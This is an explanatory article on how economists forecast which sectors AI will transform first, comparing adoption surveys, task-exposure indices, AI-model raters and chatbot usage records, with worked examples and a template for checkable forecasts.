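# Predicting which economic sectors AI transforms first: how the methods compare

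## What a forecast of AI's effect on sectors has to state

Economists, governments and investors try to predict which sectors of the economy artificial intelligence (AI) will transform first. A sector is a broad industry group in official statistics, such as construction, retail trade, or finance and insurance. The question became pressing after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave almost any office worker access to large language models, programs that read and write text. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) counts this question among the three most important open questions about AI and the economy. The other two are how AI affects productivity and jobs, and whether the huge investment in AI can last.

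Two forecasters can name different sectors as the first to be transformed by AI and both be right, because "transformed first" can mean several things. A sector may be the first to use AI, the first to use it deeply, the first to produce more per hour of work, or the first in which employment, prices or output change.

### The sequence of outcomes

These outcomes follow a rough sequence, starting with adoption. The adoption rate is the share of a sector's firms or workers that report using AI in a stated period. The main US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which is sent to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In the round that closed on 3 May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector (publishing, software, telecommunications, data hosting) reported using AI, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among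 larger firms*. The rate was 33.9% in finance and insurance and 19.8% across all businesses.

A forecast also has to state the depth of use it predicts. A firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its claims handling around AI both count as users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Depth also varies among workers. Allen reports that in November 2025, 41% of the US workforce used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

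The next outcome is productivity, usually measured as output per hour worked. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% on average, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. These figures are roughly consistent, since output per worker rises when a firm sells more, employs fewer people, or both.

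The last stage of the forecast is whether employment in the sector grows or shrinks, which depends on how customers respond to lower prices. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the theory and evidence, explains that higher productivity lowers prices. If customers respond by buying much more, employment in the sector can grow even though each unit of output takes less labour. If they don't, employment shrinks and the money customers save goes to other sectors. A sector that raises output per worker by 10% keeps its headcount only if it sells 10% more. In *AI and Employment*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) reports that 95.7% of firms in the winter 2025–26 AI supplement to the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey saw no change in total employment from AI. Information was the only sector where that share was below 92%.

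A sector can also skip stages, because customers who do the work themselves with a chatbot take business from suppliers who may never have used one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online freelance markets fell by 20 to 50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation.

Manufacturing is late on one outcome and early on another. It reports less AI use than the information sector, but its contribution to US productivity growth has risen more since the 2010s, according to *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a bulletin of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. That rise may owe little to AI. Across industries, AI use accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much contributions changed, so even a correct ranking of sectors by AI use would have poorly predicted which contributions rose most.

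### Tasks, occupations and sectors

AI affects individual tasks, so a forecast for a sector has to connect the two. A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an invoice. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a sector is a group of businesses that employ people in many occupations. The same occupation can appear in many sectors, as accountants do in hospitals, banks and car plants. To get from tasks to sectors, researchers usually start with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. They estimate each occupation's task exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. In *AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth*, Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas combined such estimates with the number of people each industry employs in each occupation to score 59 US industries.

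Forecasters can map the same occupation scores onto quite different lists of sectors. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) maps scores for 923 occupations onto the sectors used in energy statistics. Most US economic data follow the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which, as the Census Bureau explains, groups businesses with similar production processes. The first two digits of a NAICS code identify a sector, and further digits narrow it down. Each establishment, roughly a single site, gets the code of its main activity, according to Penn State Extension's *Introduction to the Industrial Classification System*.

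Industry classifications put some companies in sectors a newcomer would not expect. Drug companies count as manufacturing (NAICS 31–33), as EPA's *Pharmaceutical and Medicine Manufacturing Sector (NAICS 3254)* confirms, and life-science research firms count as professional services, so neither is part of health care. Allen suggests that this may partly explain why health care trails finance and professional services in AI use. A forecast that AI will transform medicine through drug discovery is therefore a forecast about manufacturing and professional services, and the relevant evidence is in those sectors.

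A single sector can also contain very different kinds of businesses. Professional services includes lawyers, engineers, advertising agencies and computer consultants. Çakır Melek and Miller found that its recent productivity gains were concentrated in computer systems design and miscellaneous professional services. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which scores job advertisements for exposure, found that many sectors' average scores moved from quarter to quarter as the mix of advertised work changed.

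The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) states that BTOS does not cover public administration or crop and animal production. Businesses with establishments in more than one sector count toward the national total but not toward any sector's rate. Large companies are the most likely to operate in several sectors and are also the heaviest users of AI, so the published sector rates probably miss much of their AI use.

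Investors use another list, the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS). *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses it to rank large listed companies and finds that the technology sector leads. NAICS has no technology sector and spreads such companies over information, professional services and manufacturing. GICS also places drug companies in health care, which NAICS does not. The forecast "technology first, health care later" can therefore be sensible under GICS but untestable under NAICS.

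### Order, date and size

A forecaster can claim that sectors will change in a certain order, that each will pass a threshold by a certain date, or that the change will reach a certain size. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The order of sectors seems to be the easiest part to forecast correctly, at least for AI use. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares the share of firms in each sector that used AI in 2017, before ChatGPT, with the share in 2025–26. The correlation across sectors is 0.89. Copying the 2017 ranking would have got most of the later one right, though sectors close together in the ranking may have swapped places. Survey error also makes such sectors hard to separate. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, puts the standard errors of BTOS sector rates at about 1 to 3 percentage points. Information led finance by 5.8 points in May 2026.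 If both rates had a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.2, and a 90% confidence interval would include zero.

The 2017 ranking can't be used to predict when a sector will reach a given level of adoption, and that date depends on how adoption is measured. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". By Allen's figures, the rate in manufacturing jumped by 7.5 points, or 159%, which implies a rise from just under 5% to a little over 12%. The change in wording would therefore have decided whether a forecast of the month when manufacturing would pass 10% was correct.

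A forecast of the size of AI's effect also has to state whether it measures productivity growth within a sector or the sector's contribution to growth in the whole economy. The contribution is roughly the sector's productivity growth multiplied by its share of value added. A sector with 4% of value added and 5% productivity growth adds 0.2 percentage points to national productivity growth, less than the 0.24 points added by a sector with 12% of value added and 2% growth. This is how retail trade can rank among the top four contributors to US productivity growth since late 2022 despite its low AI use.

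Claims about the size of AI's effect also transfer poorly between countries. Davis, in *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, reports that since early 2024 productivity has grown by 3.7% a year in the three US sectors most exposed to AI (information, finance and professional services) and by 1.7% in other US sectors. He found no link between exposure and productivity growth in the European Union, although he used the US exposure score for each sector. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* reports that finance in the UK is highly exposed but reduced productivity growth over the past year, while retail and wholesale were among the largest positive contributors.

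### Four kinds of evidence

Exposure indices are published scores of what AI could do, task by task, as judged by researchers or by a language model following their instructions. Usage-based indices also draw on records of what people ask a chatbot to do. Both kinds measure potential, which comes before the first outcome in the sequence. An index built on judgments covers an indefinite future period and gives no dates. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that such measures capture whether automation is feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely and how fast it is. Adoption can fall far short of potential. The OECD finds, for example, that computer and electronics manufacturing has significant potential for AI but has yet to adopt it widely. Exposure still has some value for predicting later outcomes. Pabilonia and colleagues found that labour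 productivity grew clearly faster in more exposed industries from 2021 to 2024. However, that period starts before ChatGPT, and the link with total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital and other inputs, was not statistically significant.

Surveys record what firms or workers say they do. They cover use directly and, with extra questions, depth and employment, but they look only a short way ahead. BTOS asks whether a business expects to use AI in the next six months, and the answers have been informative over that period. The Economic Innovation Group noticed that expected use began to climb in August 2024 and that actual use picked up at the start of 2025. Executives will look further ahead. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 of them, who expected the largest productivity gains of 2026 in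 high-skill services and finance. Payment data are similar to surveys but can give a very different level of use. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), while the BTOS rate that month was about 25%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Productivity trials compare people who do a job with AI and people who do it without, ideally after assigning them at random. They give the most direct evidence that AI raises productivity, but only for a task or a team. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report gains of 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in field experiments, and note that over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. A trial measures only the tool available at the time, and later models may do better. To predict a sector's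 gain from a trial, a forecaster has to know how much of the sector's work resembles the task in the trial and how many of its workers will use the tool.

Diffusion curves trace how earlier technologies, such as electric motors and computers, spread over time. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off at a ceiling. Of the four methods, forecasting from these curves has the longest horizon, years or decades, and is the only one that routinely produces dates. It predicts how widely a technology will be used, but provides little information about how that use will affect productivity or jobs. The forecast depends on which earlier technology is chosen for comparison and what ceiling is assumed, and early data can fit many ceilings about equally well.

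### A template for a usable forecast

A forecast is usable if someone else can check it later without asking its author what it meant. That requires stating the outcome, data source, weighting, sector list, date and probability.

A forecast has to state even less obvious details, such as how it weights firms, because weighting alone can nearly double a number. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of US firms used AI when every firm counted equally (firm-weighted), and 32% when each firm counted by its number of workers (employment-weighted).

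A forecast that relies on survey data has to state the wording of the question, because the wording can change for reasons unrelated to the economy. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) has asked businesses since 19 October 2026 whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets.

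Sector definitions also change. BTOS still uses the 2017 version of NAICS, but the Census Bureau plans to move most of its programmes to the 2022 version by the end of 2027. The 2022 version groups online shops with physical ones by the products they sell, and reorganises parts of the information sector. A forecast for retail or information in 2028 should specify which version it uses and what happens to the forecast if the data series breaks.

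The probability lets a reader tell a confident forecast from a hedge and grade the forecaster with a scoring rule. The threshold and probability in the example below are only illustrations.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The stage in the sequence, with a threshold, a rank or a size | At least 50% of businesses used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
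| Data source | Country, series and question wording | US, BTOS, wording in use since 19 October 2026; void if the Census Bureau changes the scope of the question |
| Weighting | By firm or by employment | Firm-weighted |
| Sector list | Classification, version and code | Finance and insurance, NAICS 52, 2017 version, or 2022 if BTOS has switched |
| Date | The period the data describe | The last two-week reference period that ends in 2027 |
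| Probability | A single number | 60% |

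## Ranking sectors by the tasks AI could speed up

An exposure index can rank every sector, including those that BTOS leaves out, such as public administration. Researchers need only task ratings and counts of the people who do those tasks, so they can score a sector before any firm in it has bought an AI tool. To build most indices, researchers rate each task in O\*NET, average the ratings within each occupation, and then average the occupations within each sector, weighted by how many people the sector employs in each.

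### From task ratings to a sector score

Most later work copies or adapts the rating method of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. For the 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, they asked whether access to a large language model would at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The answer puts each task in one of four classes:

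- **E0, no exposure:** AI does not halve the time, or it makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- **E2, exposure through software:** a chatbot alone can't halve the time, but software built on top of it could.
- **E3, exposure through vision:** the saving depends on AI that can handle images.

Each task then gets a score of 1 if it is E1, 0 if it is E0, or d, a weight between 0 and 1, if it is E2 or E3. Eloundou and colleagues usually set d at 0.5, because tasks that need extra software also need extra investment. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" counting double.

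Suppose an occupation has two core tasks, one E1 and one E2, and two supplementary tasks, one E1 and one E0. With d at 0.5, its score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 0.67. If 40% of a sector's workers have this occupation and the other 60% have one that scores 0.10, the sector scores 0.33. The score doesn't measure the share of jobs AI will replace or the share of working time it will save. An occupation scores 0.5 if chatbots can speed up half its tasks, but also if all its tasks could be sped up only with additional software.

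Using these ratings, Eloundou and colleagues found that chatbots alone could speed up about 15% of tasks. Adding software and vision raised the share to between 47% and 56%, depending on whether people or OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the tasks. Industries that process information scored high, while manufacturing, agriculture and mining scored low.

The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed AI output for OpenAI. They knew the technology well but had not worked in most of the occupations they rated. They and GPT-4 gave the same answer on direct exposure (E1) for 80.8% of tasks. But both put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and two raters choosing that share at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was 0.22 for E1 alone, against 0.65 when E1 and E2 counted equally. People and GPT-4 therefore agreed fairly well on which tasks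 AI might eventually speed up, but poorly on which ones a chatbot could speed up immediately. A forecast for the next year or two depends mainly on the direct-exposure ratings, which are less reliable.

### The weight on software-dependent tasks

The choice of d can reverse a ranking. Suppose that chatbots alone can speed up 30% of the tasks in sector A, and that another 20% need further software or vision. In sector B the shares are 20% and 50%. Sector A might employ many writers and translators, while most of sector B's staff work inside company databases. Their scores are:

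A = 0.30 + 0.20d

B = 0.20 + 0.50d

A leads B by 0.30 to 0.20 at d = 0, but B leads by 0.45 to 0.40 at d = 0.5. The two are equal when 0.10 = 0.30d, so the order flips at d = 1/3.

For a forecaster, d is best treated as a guess about how much of the missing software firms will have in place by the forecast date. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025; updated 2026), a British study, describes d = 0.5 as a scenario in which about half of the feasible integrations spread in the near term. A forecast for next year would therefore use a lower d than one for 2035, and the same ratings would put A first in the earlier forecast and B first in the later one. The formula also applies one d to every sector, although firms in some sectors will find it much harder than others to connect AI to their records. A forecaster could instead give each sector its own d.

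Data on current use can narrow the choice only a little. Henseke and colleagues estimated how strongly workers' reported use of AI rises with direct exposure and with exposure that depends on software or vision. With their benchmark AI rater, the relationship was about a third as strong for the second kind of exposure as for the first (a ratio of 0.335, with a standard error of 0.127). They measured both kinds as ranks, so the ratio is only a rough guide to d. Even if we treat the ratio as d, its 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.58 is too wide to determine the order of A and B.

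### Indices built on abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, start from human abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET describes each occupation by 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, and records how prevalent and how important each one is. Survey participants recruited online rated how closely each ability relates to each of ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation and language modelling. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by their prevalence and importance:

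occupation score = Σ (ability exposure × prevalence × importance) / Σ (prevalence × importance)

To isolate the effect of language models, Felten and colleagues kept the ratings for language modelling and gave the other nine applications a weight of zero. This hardly changed the result, since the new occupation scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. The index seems mainly to separate mental from physical work, whichever kind of AI it measures.

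When the language-model version's scores are averaged by industry, legal services rank first, securities and commodities trading second, and two insurance industries next. These industries belong to the NAICS sectors for professional services and finance. Education also ranks high, and 14 of the 20 most exposed occupations are types of college or university teacher. Judges rank 17th. Their work requires reading, listening and reasoning, which relate closely to what language models do, but the method doesn't measure whether AI could speed up any particular part of that work. Its scores also have no natural unit, so they can be used to rank sectors but not to estimate the share of a sector's work that AI could speed up.

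The OECD took a third approach in 2026 with its AI Capability Gap index, which it designed for looking 5 to 10 years ahead. The index rates AI on nine indicators, including language, social interaction, problem solving and creativity, and compares those ratings with what each occupation requires. A small gap means high exposure. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks*, office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any occupational group, at 0.8, followed by production at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5, and sales at 2.6. Legal and education occupations have a gap of 5.8, and community and social services have the largest, at 6.4.

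The OECD's ranking nearly reverses parts of the others. Legal services lead the Felten index, but legal occupations are among the least exposed by the OECD's measure. Food preparation ranks higher by the OECD's measure than in the other rankings. Eloundou and colleagues gave an average score of only 0.06 to the occupations that need the least training, including food preparation workers and dishwashers.

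The conflict probably comes from what each index compares. A lawyer's job makes high demands in many domains, so AI falls well short of meeting them all even if it can halve the time needed for much of the reading and drafting. A kitchen job demands less in each domain, so the gap is small even if no affordable robot can yet do the work. The OECD index also counts physical capabilities such as robotics and machine vision, which the Eloundou rubric mostly leaves out because it is about chatbots. The OECD index is therefore closer to measuring whether AI could meet all the demands of a job, and the Eloundou index is closer to measuring whether AI could save a worker time. The OECD does not offer its index as a prediction of automation or job loss, as Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* points out. The Eloundou ratings deserve more weight in forecasts of AI use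 in law firms over the next two years.

### How design choices change who counts as exposed

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much such scores depend on how researchers build them. They had seven AI models rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a recent version of O\*NET. The models are open-weight, so other researchers can download them and repeat the ratings. They kept the four classes but rewrote the definitions for the AI of 2026, instructing the models to assume an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms, and work in email and spreadsheets with the worker's own access.

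Mouchel and colleagues gave each model context in half of the runs. This context consisted of news and research passages about the task, six facts about working conditions in the occupation, and an instruction to split the task into steps and judge it by the step that takes the most time. For each half, they combined the seven ratings in two ways. One was a plain average, and the other was calibration, which weighted the models so that the combined score tracked how much people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for each task.

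Five counts of the same US labour force gave different numbers of workers in occupations that score above 0.5, with d at 0.5. The count was 69.0 million without context or calibration, 49.9 million with calibration alone, 39.0 million with context alone, and 30.1 million with both. The 2023 GPT-4 ratings gave 36.2 million.

The instruction to find the slowest step suggests that context lowered the scores mainly because models often decided AI could not speed that step up. The experiment can't confirm this, since all the parts of the context were added and removed together. Calibration favoured whichever model gave the lowest scores, because it aimed to match recorded Claude use and only 7.6% of the tasks had any. One cautious model, Qwen3, ended up with just over half of the total weight.

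Changing d had a larger effect still, particularly on the 2023 ratings.

| Weight d | 2023 GPT-4 ratings | 2026 ratings with context | 2026 ratings with context and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
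| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

*US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, from Mouchel and colleagues.*

The 2023 count rises more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom row. GPT-4 classified 41.4% of tasks as E2 or E3, the classes that d applies to, while the 2026 models with context classified only 12% to 24% that way. Most of them also placed more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did. Whether the new index shows more exposure than the old one therefore depends on d. Mouchel and colleagues call d a normative choice that no evidence can settle. That is fair for an index of workers' current exposure, but a dated forecast implies a claim about how far integration will have gone by that date, which can later be checked and found wrong.

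The order of occupations changed less, at least at the usual weight of d = 0.5, where the fully adjusted 2026 index and the 2023 ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation fell to 0.54 at d = 0, so the two indices differ most on direct exposure, as the human raters and GPT-4 did in 2023.

Some occupations' scores changed substantially even at d = 0.5. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Among broad occupational groups, only legal work and business and financial operations scored higher than in 2023, and healthcare practitioners had one of the largest falls. These changes would tend to raise professional services and finance in a sector ranking and lower health care.

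The new ratings seem better at identifying tasks for which people already use AI. Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks that GPT-4 had rated as at least partly exposed, and compared those with recorded Claude use to those without. The 2023 score ranked the task with recorded use higher 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The four versions of the new index did so 64% to 67% of the time. But people in the relevant occupations have not checked the new labels. The seven models are also fairly small, and their ratings may underestimate what the largest systems can do.

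### Disagreement between AI raters

Researchers who use a language model to rate tasks also have to choose the model. Henseke and colleagues gave identical instructions to nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai. The models rated 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups. The researchers then scored the jobs of several thousand workers, weighting each activity by how important the worker had said it was. Their threshold was a 25% time saving, half of what Eloundou and colleagues required.

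The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model rated them. The ranking varied much less, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs of models. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but left the order mostly unchanged. A claim that one sector is more exposed than another can therefore hold even if the model and threshold change, but a figure such as "38% of jobs in this sector are highly exposed" is hard to interpret without knowing both.

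Averaging ratings from several AI models makes a ranking more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, a single model scored 0.75 and the average of all nine scored 0.96. The models should come from different generations as well as different developers, because successive Google models disagreed with each other about as much as models from different companies did. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models share. They have probably learned from many of the same articles about which jobs AI will change, so they could agree closely and still be wrong.

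Henseke and colleagues also checked the index against what workers report. An increase in exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with an increase of 0.226 in the probability of using AI software at work. The increase fell to 0.149 after they accounted for whether the worker used automated machinery, decision-support software or information-sharing technology, so about a third of the link between exposure and AI use reflects digital work in general. Exposure also had a correlation of 0.82 with how far people in an occupation can work from home.

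The overlap between AI exposure, remote work and past software spending does little harm to a forecast of adoption, because workers who already use a lot of software are probably more likely to take up AI. But if information and finance rank high on all three, the rankings partly measure the same thing, so the third should add little to a forecaster's confidence. The overlap is a bigger problem for claims about cause, since a change in highly exposed sectors may come from remote work or ordinary software.

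### How far published indices agree

Indices of generative AI broadly agree on the order of occupations. The Henseke index has rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures built for generative AI. It matches the human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues as closely as it matches the GPT-4 ratings, so the agreement is not only between language models. Its correlation is only 0.21 with a 2018 index of suitability for machine learning, and −0.58 with the automation probabilities that Frey and Osborne published in 2017. Those earlier indices covered other technologies, so rankings from before about 2020 are unsuitable for forecasting the effects of chatbots and agents, even if their titles mention AI.

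Agreement is much weaker at the top of the rankings. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues listed the five most exposed occupations in each of several indices. The top five include genetic counsellors and actuaries in the original Felten index, survey researchers and translators in the Eloundou index, and data entry keyers and typists in an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO). No occupation appears in more than one of these three lists.

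Exposure indices can be highly correlated yet rank different sectors first, because much of their agreement comes from separating desk work from manual work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) compared the Eloundou and Felten indices on 754 US occupations. On both indices, the more exposed occupations had less dull, dirty or dangerous working conditions. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and pay, the link was no longer distinguishable from zero for the Eloundou index but remained for Felten's. Yu also notes that both indices draw on O\*NET, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. This suggests that exposure indices can reliably rank finance above construction, but that the order of finance, information and professional services will depend on the index.

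### What a sector average hides

Sector rankings may be steadier than occupation rankings because some rating errors cancel out when researchers average many occupations. Henseke and colleagues rebuilt their index from a different survey with different questions. The two versions had a correlation of 0.94 across broad groups defined by occupation and industry. The averages still omit several things a forecaster needs.

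An average does not show how exposure is spread across a sector's jobs. A sector scores 0.40 if every job scores 0.40, and also if half the jobs score 0.80 and the other half score zero. In the first sector, AI might save everyone a little time. In the second, it could transform half of the jobs and leave the rest unchanged, which is a very different forecast for employment.

The average also doesn't show which part of the business the exposed work belongs to. One sector may be exposed because AI can help make what it sells, such as legal advice or software, and another only because it has accounts and personnel departments, as other sectors do. O\*NET has a single task list for each occupation, so an accountant in a hospital gets the same score as one in a bank, even if their systems and rules differ.

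Weighting by headcount can understate the potential savings from AI. Suppose that a fifth of a sector's workers score 0.80 and the rest score 0.10. The sector's headcount-weighted score is 0.24. If the high-scoring fifth earn half the wages, weighting by pay raises the score to 0.45. Pay is therefore the better weight for forecasting savings, though headcount is better for forecasting how many workers AI will affect.

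Sector scores also become outdated as staffing changes. In Britain, average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24. Henseke and colleagues traced almost all of the rise to people moving into more exposed occupations, while the mix of tasks within occupations hardly changed. A forecaster who applies new ratings to old employment counts would miss most of such a shift.

### What the ratings leave out

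Exposure scores don't include prices. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) points out that the indices contain no information on relative wages, so what is technically feasible can differ widely from what is worth paying for. Software that costs $1 million to connect to a firm's records may quickly pay for itself at an insurer with 5,000 claims handlers but never do so at a small clinic, even though the task has the same rating in both. Sectors made up of small firms may therefore adopt AI later than their exposure suggests, unless suppliers sell them ready-made integrations. The scores also leave out demand, so they can't show whether a sector will hire or cut staff.

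The weight d partly accounts for missing software, but not for the need to reorganise work. Halving the time for one step does not speed up the final product if the next step still takes a week. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the indices rate tasks in the work process as it exists now. If a firm redesigns the process, some tasks disappear without AI ever doing them, including tasks with low ratings.

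The ratings account inconsistently for legal and customary limits on AI use. Eloundou and colleagues report that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks for which a rule or custom calls for human judgment, such as counselling. Mouchel and colleagues wrote more explicit instructions, which put tasks that legally require sign-off in person in E0 and workflows with compliance constraints in E2. A forecaster who starts from such scores and then lowers a sector's ranking for regulation may count the same obstacle twice.

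The 2023 ratings also describe old technology, though researchers were still using them in 2026. Eloundou and colleagues told raters to imagine the chatbots then available to the public, from the generation before GPT-4, and counted image capabilities only as an add-on. Asking a newer model to redo the ratings does not necessarily bring them up to date. In the British study, average scores fell from 0.40 to 0.29 across three generations of Google models, while those from OpenAI's models rose and then fell back. The rating instructions have to describe what current AI can do, as those from Mouchel and colleagues do.

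Better AI can change the order of sectors as well as their scores, because it moves tasks from E2 into E1. Suppose general-purpose agents learn to handle 40% of the tasks that used to need special software in each of sectors A and B. Direct exposure rises from 30% to 38% in A and from 20% to 40% in B. Sector B now ranks above A even at d = 0, although nobody in either sector has built new software.

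## Ranking sectors by records of chatbot use

AI companies keep records of what people ask their chatbots to do, and those records can replace some of the guesswork in exposure ratings. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have published figures that link conversations to kinds of work. Researchers turn these figures into usage-based indices of occupations, which a forecaster can average by sector using the same staffing data as before. The main weakness is that one company's chatbot users are not a representative sample of the workforce.

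### From conversations to tasks

Anthropic publishes its figures as the Anthropic Economic Index. Its researchers use a program called Clio, which represents the meaning of each conversation and each O\*NET task as a list of numbers. Clio then assigns the conversation to the task with the most similar numbers, as Yin and Ogut explain in *Who Uses AI?* (2026). Microsoft's researchers took about 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant from September 2024, matched them to work activities, and gave each occupation an applicability score between 0 and 1. OpenAI uses broader categories. Its *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) links consumer use of ChatGPT in nearly 100 countries to 165 work activities.

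Matching chatbot requests to jobs is difficult because many requests could belong to dozens of jobs. Yin and Ogut cite a St. Louis Fed working paper by Bick and colleagues, who found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations had been matched to the task "edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include that task. The most common 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of AI use in chat records, compared with 19% in a survey where workers described their own use.

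The records also describe the user's task but not the user's job or employer. For the June 2026 release of its index, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude mostly for other things. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) also reports that workers use AI for tasks outside their occupation.

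If a hospital manager asks Claude to write a short program, the session counts as programming. Researchers who rank sectors then use staffing data to assign most of that use to the sectors that employ programmers, and very little to health care.

### Calculating observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a paper published by Anthropic, combined Claude records with the Eloundou ratings in a measure they call observed exposure. It is meant to show which of the tasks that AI could speed up are already being done with AI at work. Mouchel and colleagues write out the calculation, which in words is:

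task score = (1 if Claude has at least 100 recorded work uses for the task, otherwise 0) × (1 if the Eloundou score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × automation weight

The automation weight is 1 if users always hand the whole task to Claude and 0.5 if they always work through it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time workers spend on each task.

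Suppose an occupation has four tasks of equal length. Users fully automate the first, so it scores 1. They do the second together with Claude, so it scores 0.5. The third has only 60 recorded uses, too few to count, so it scores 0. The fourth has 5,000 uses, but Eloundou and colleagues rated it as not exposed, so it also scores 0. The occupation's observed exposure is the average of the four scores, 0.375.

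Computer programmers come first on this measure, at 75%. Customer service representatives are second, largely because businesses have built Claude into their software through its application programming interface (API), and Anthropic finds that API users automate tasks much more often than consumers do. According to the Eloundou ratings, AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations as a group, while observed exposure is 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory treat the gap as room for further adoption.

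About 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Some other occupations may score low because they are small. The threshold of 100 applies to total uses, not uses per worker, so a task that only a few thousand people perform can fall below it even if most of them use Claude. Sectors with many small, specialised occupations will therefore tend to score too low.

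### Why observed exposure can't validate the older index

Observed exposure is zero for every task that the Eloundou ratings class as unexposed, however much people use Claude for it. Using the measure as evidence that those ratings were right is therefore circular.

Suppose an index rates 50 of 100 tasks as exposed and the other 50 as unexposed, and its ratings have no connection with actual use. People use Claude for 20 tasks in each group. Observed exposure counts the 20 used tasks in the exposed group but sets the 20 in the unexposed group to zero. A researcher who tests the index against observed exposure will therefore find use in 40% of the exposed tasks and none of the unexposed ones, and the ratings will wrongly appear informative.

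Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It doesn't affect their finding that the 2023 scores predicted which tasks had recorded use barely better than chance, because that comparison covered only tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed.

Unfiltered usage supports the older ratings more strongly. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of Claude use was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as at least partly exposed. Unexposed tasks accounted for only 3% of use, though they are over 40% of all tasks in the GPT-4 ratings. But people were unlikely to bring many manual tasks to a chatbot, so this is mostly evidence that the ratings can separate desk work from manual work.

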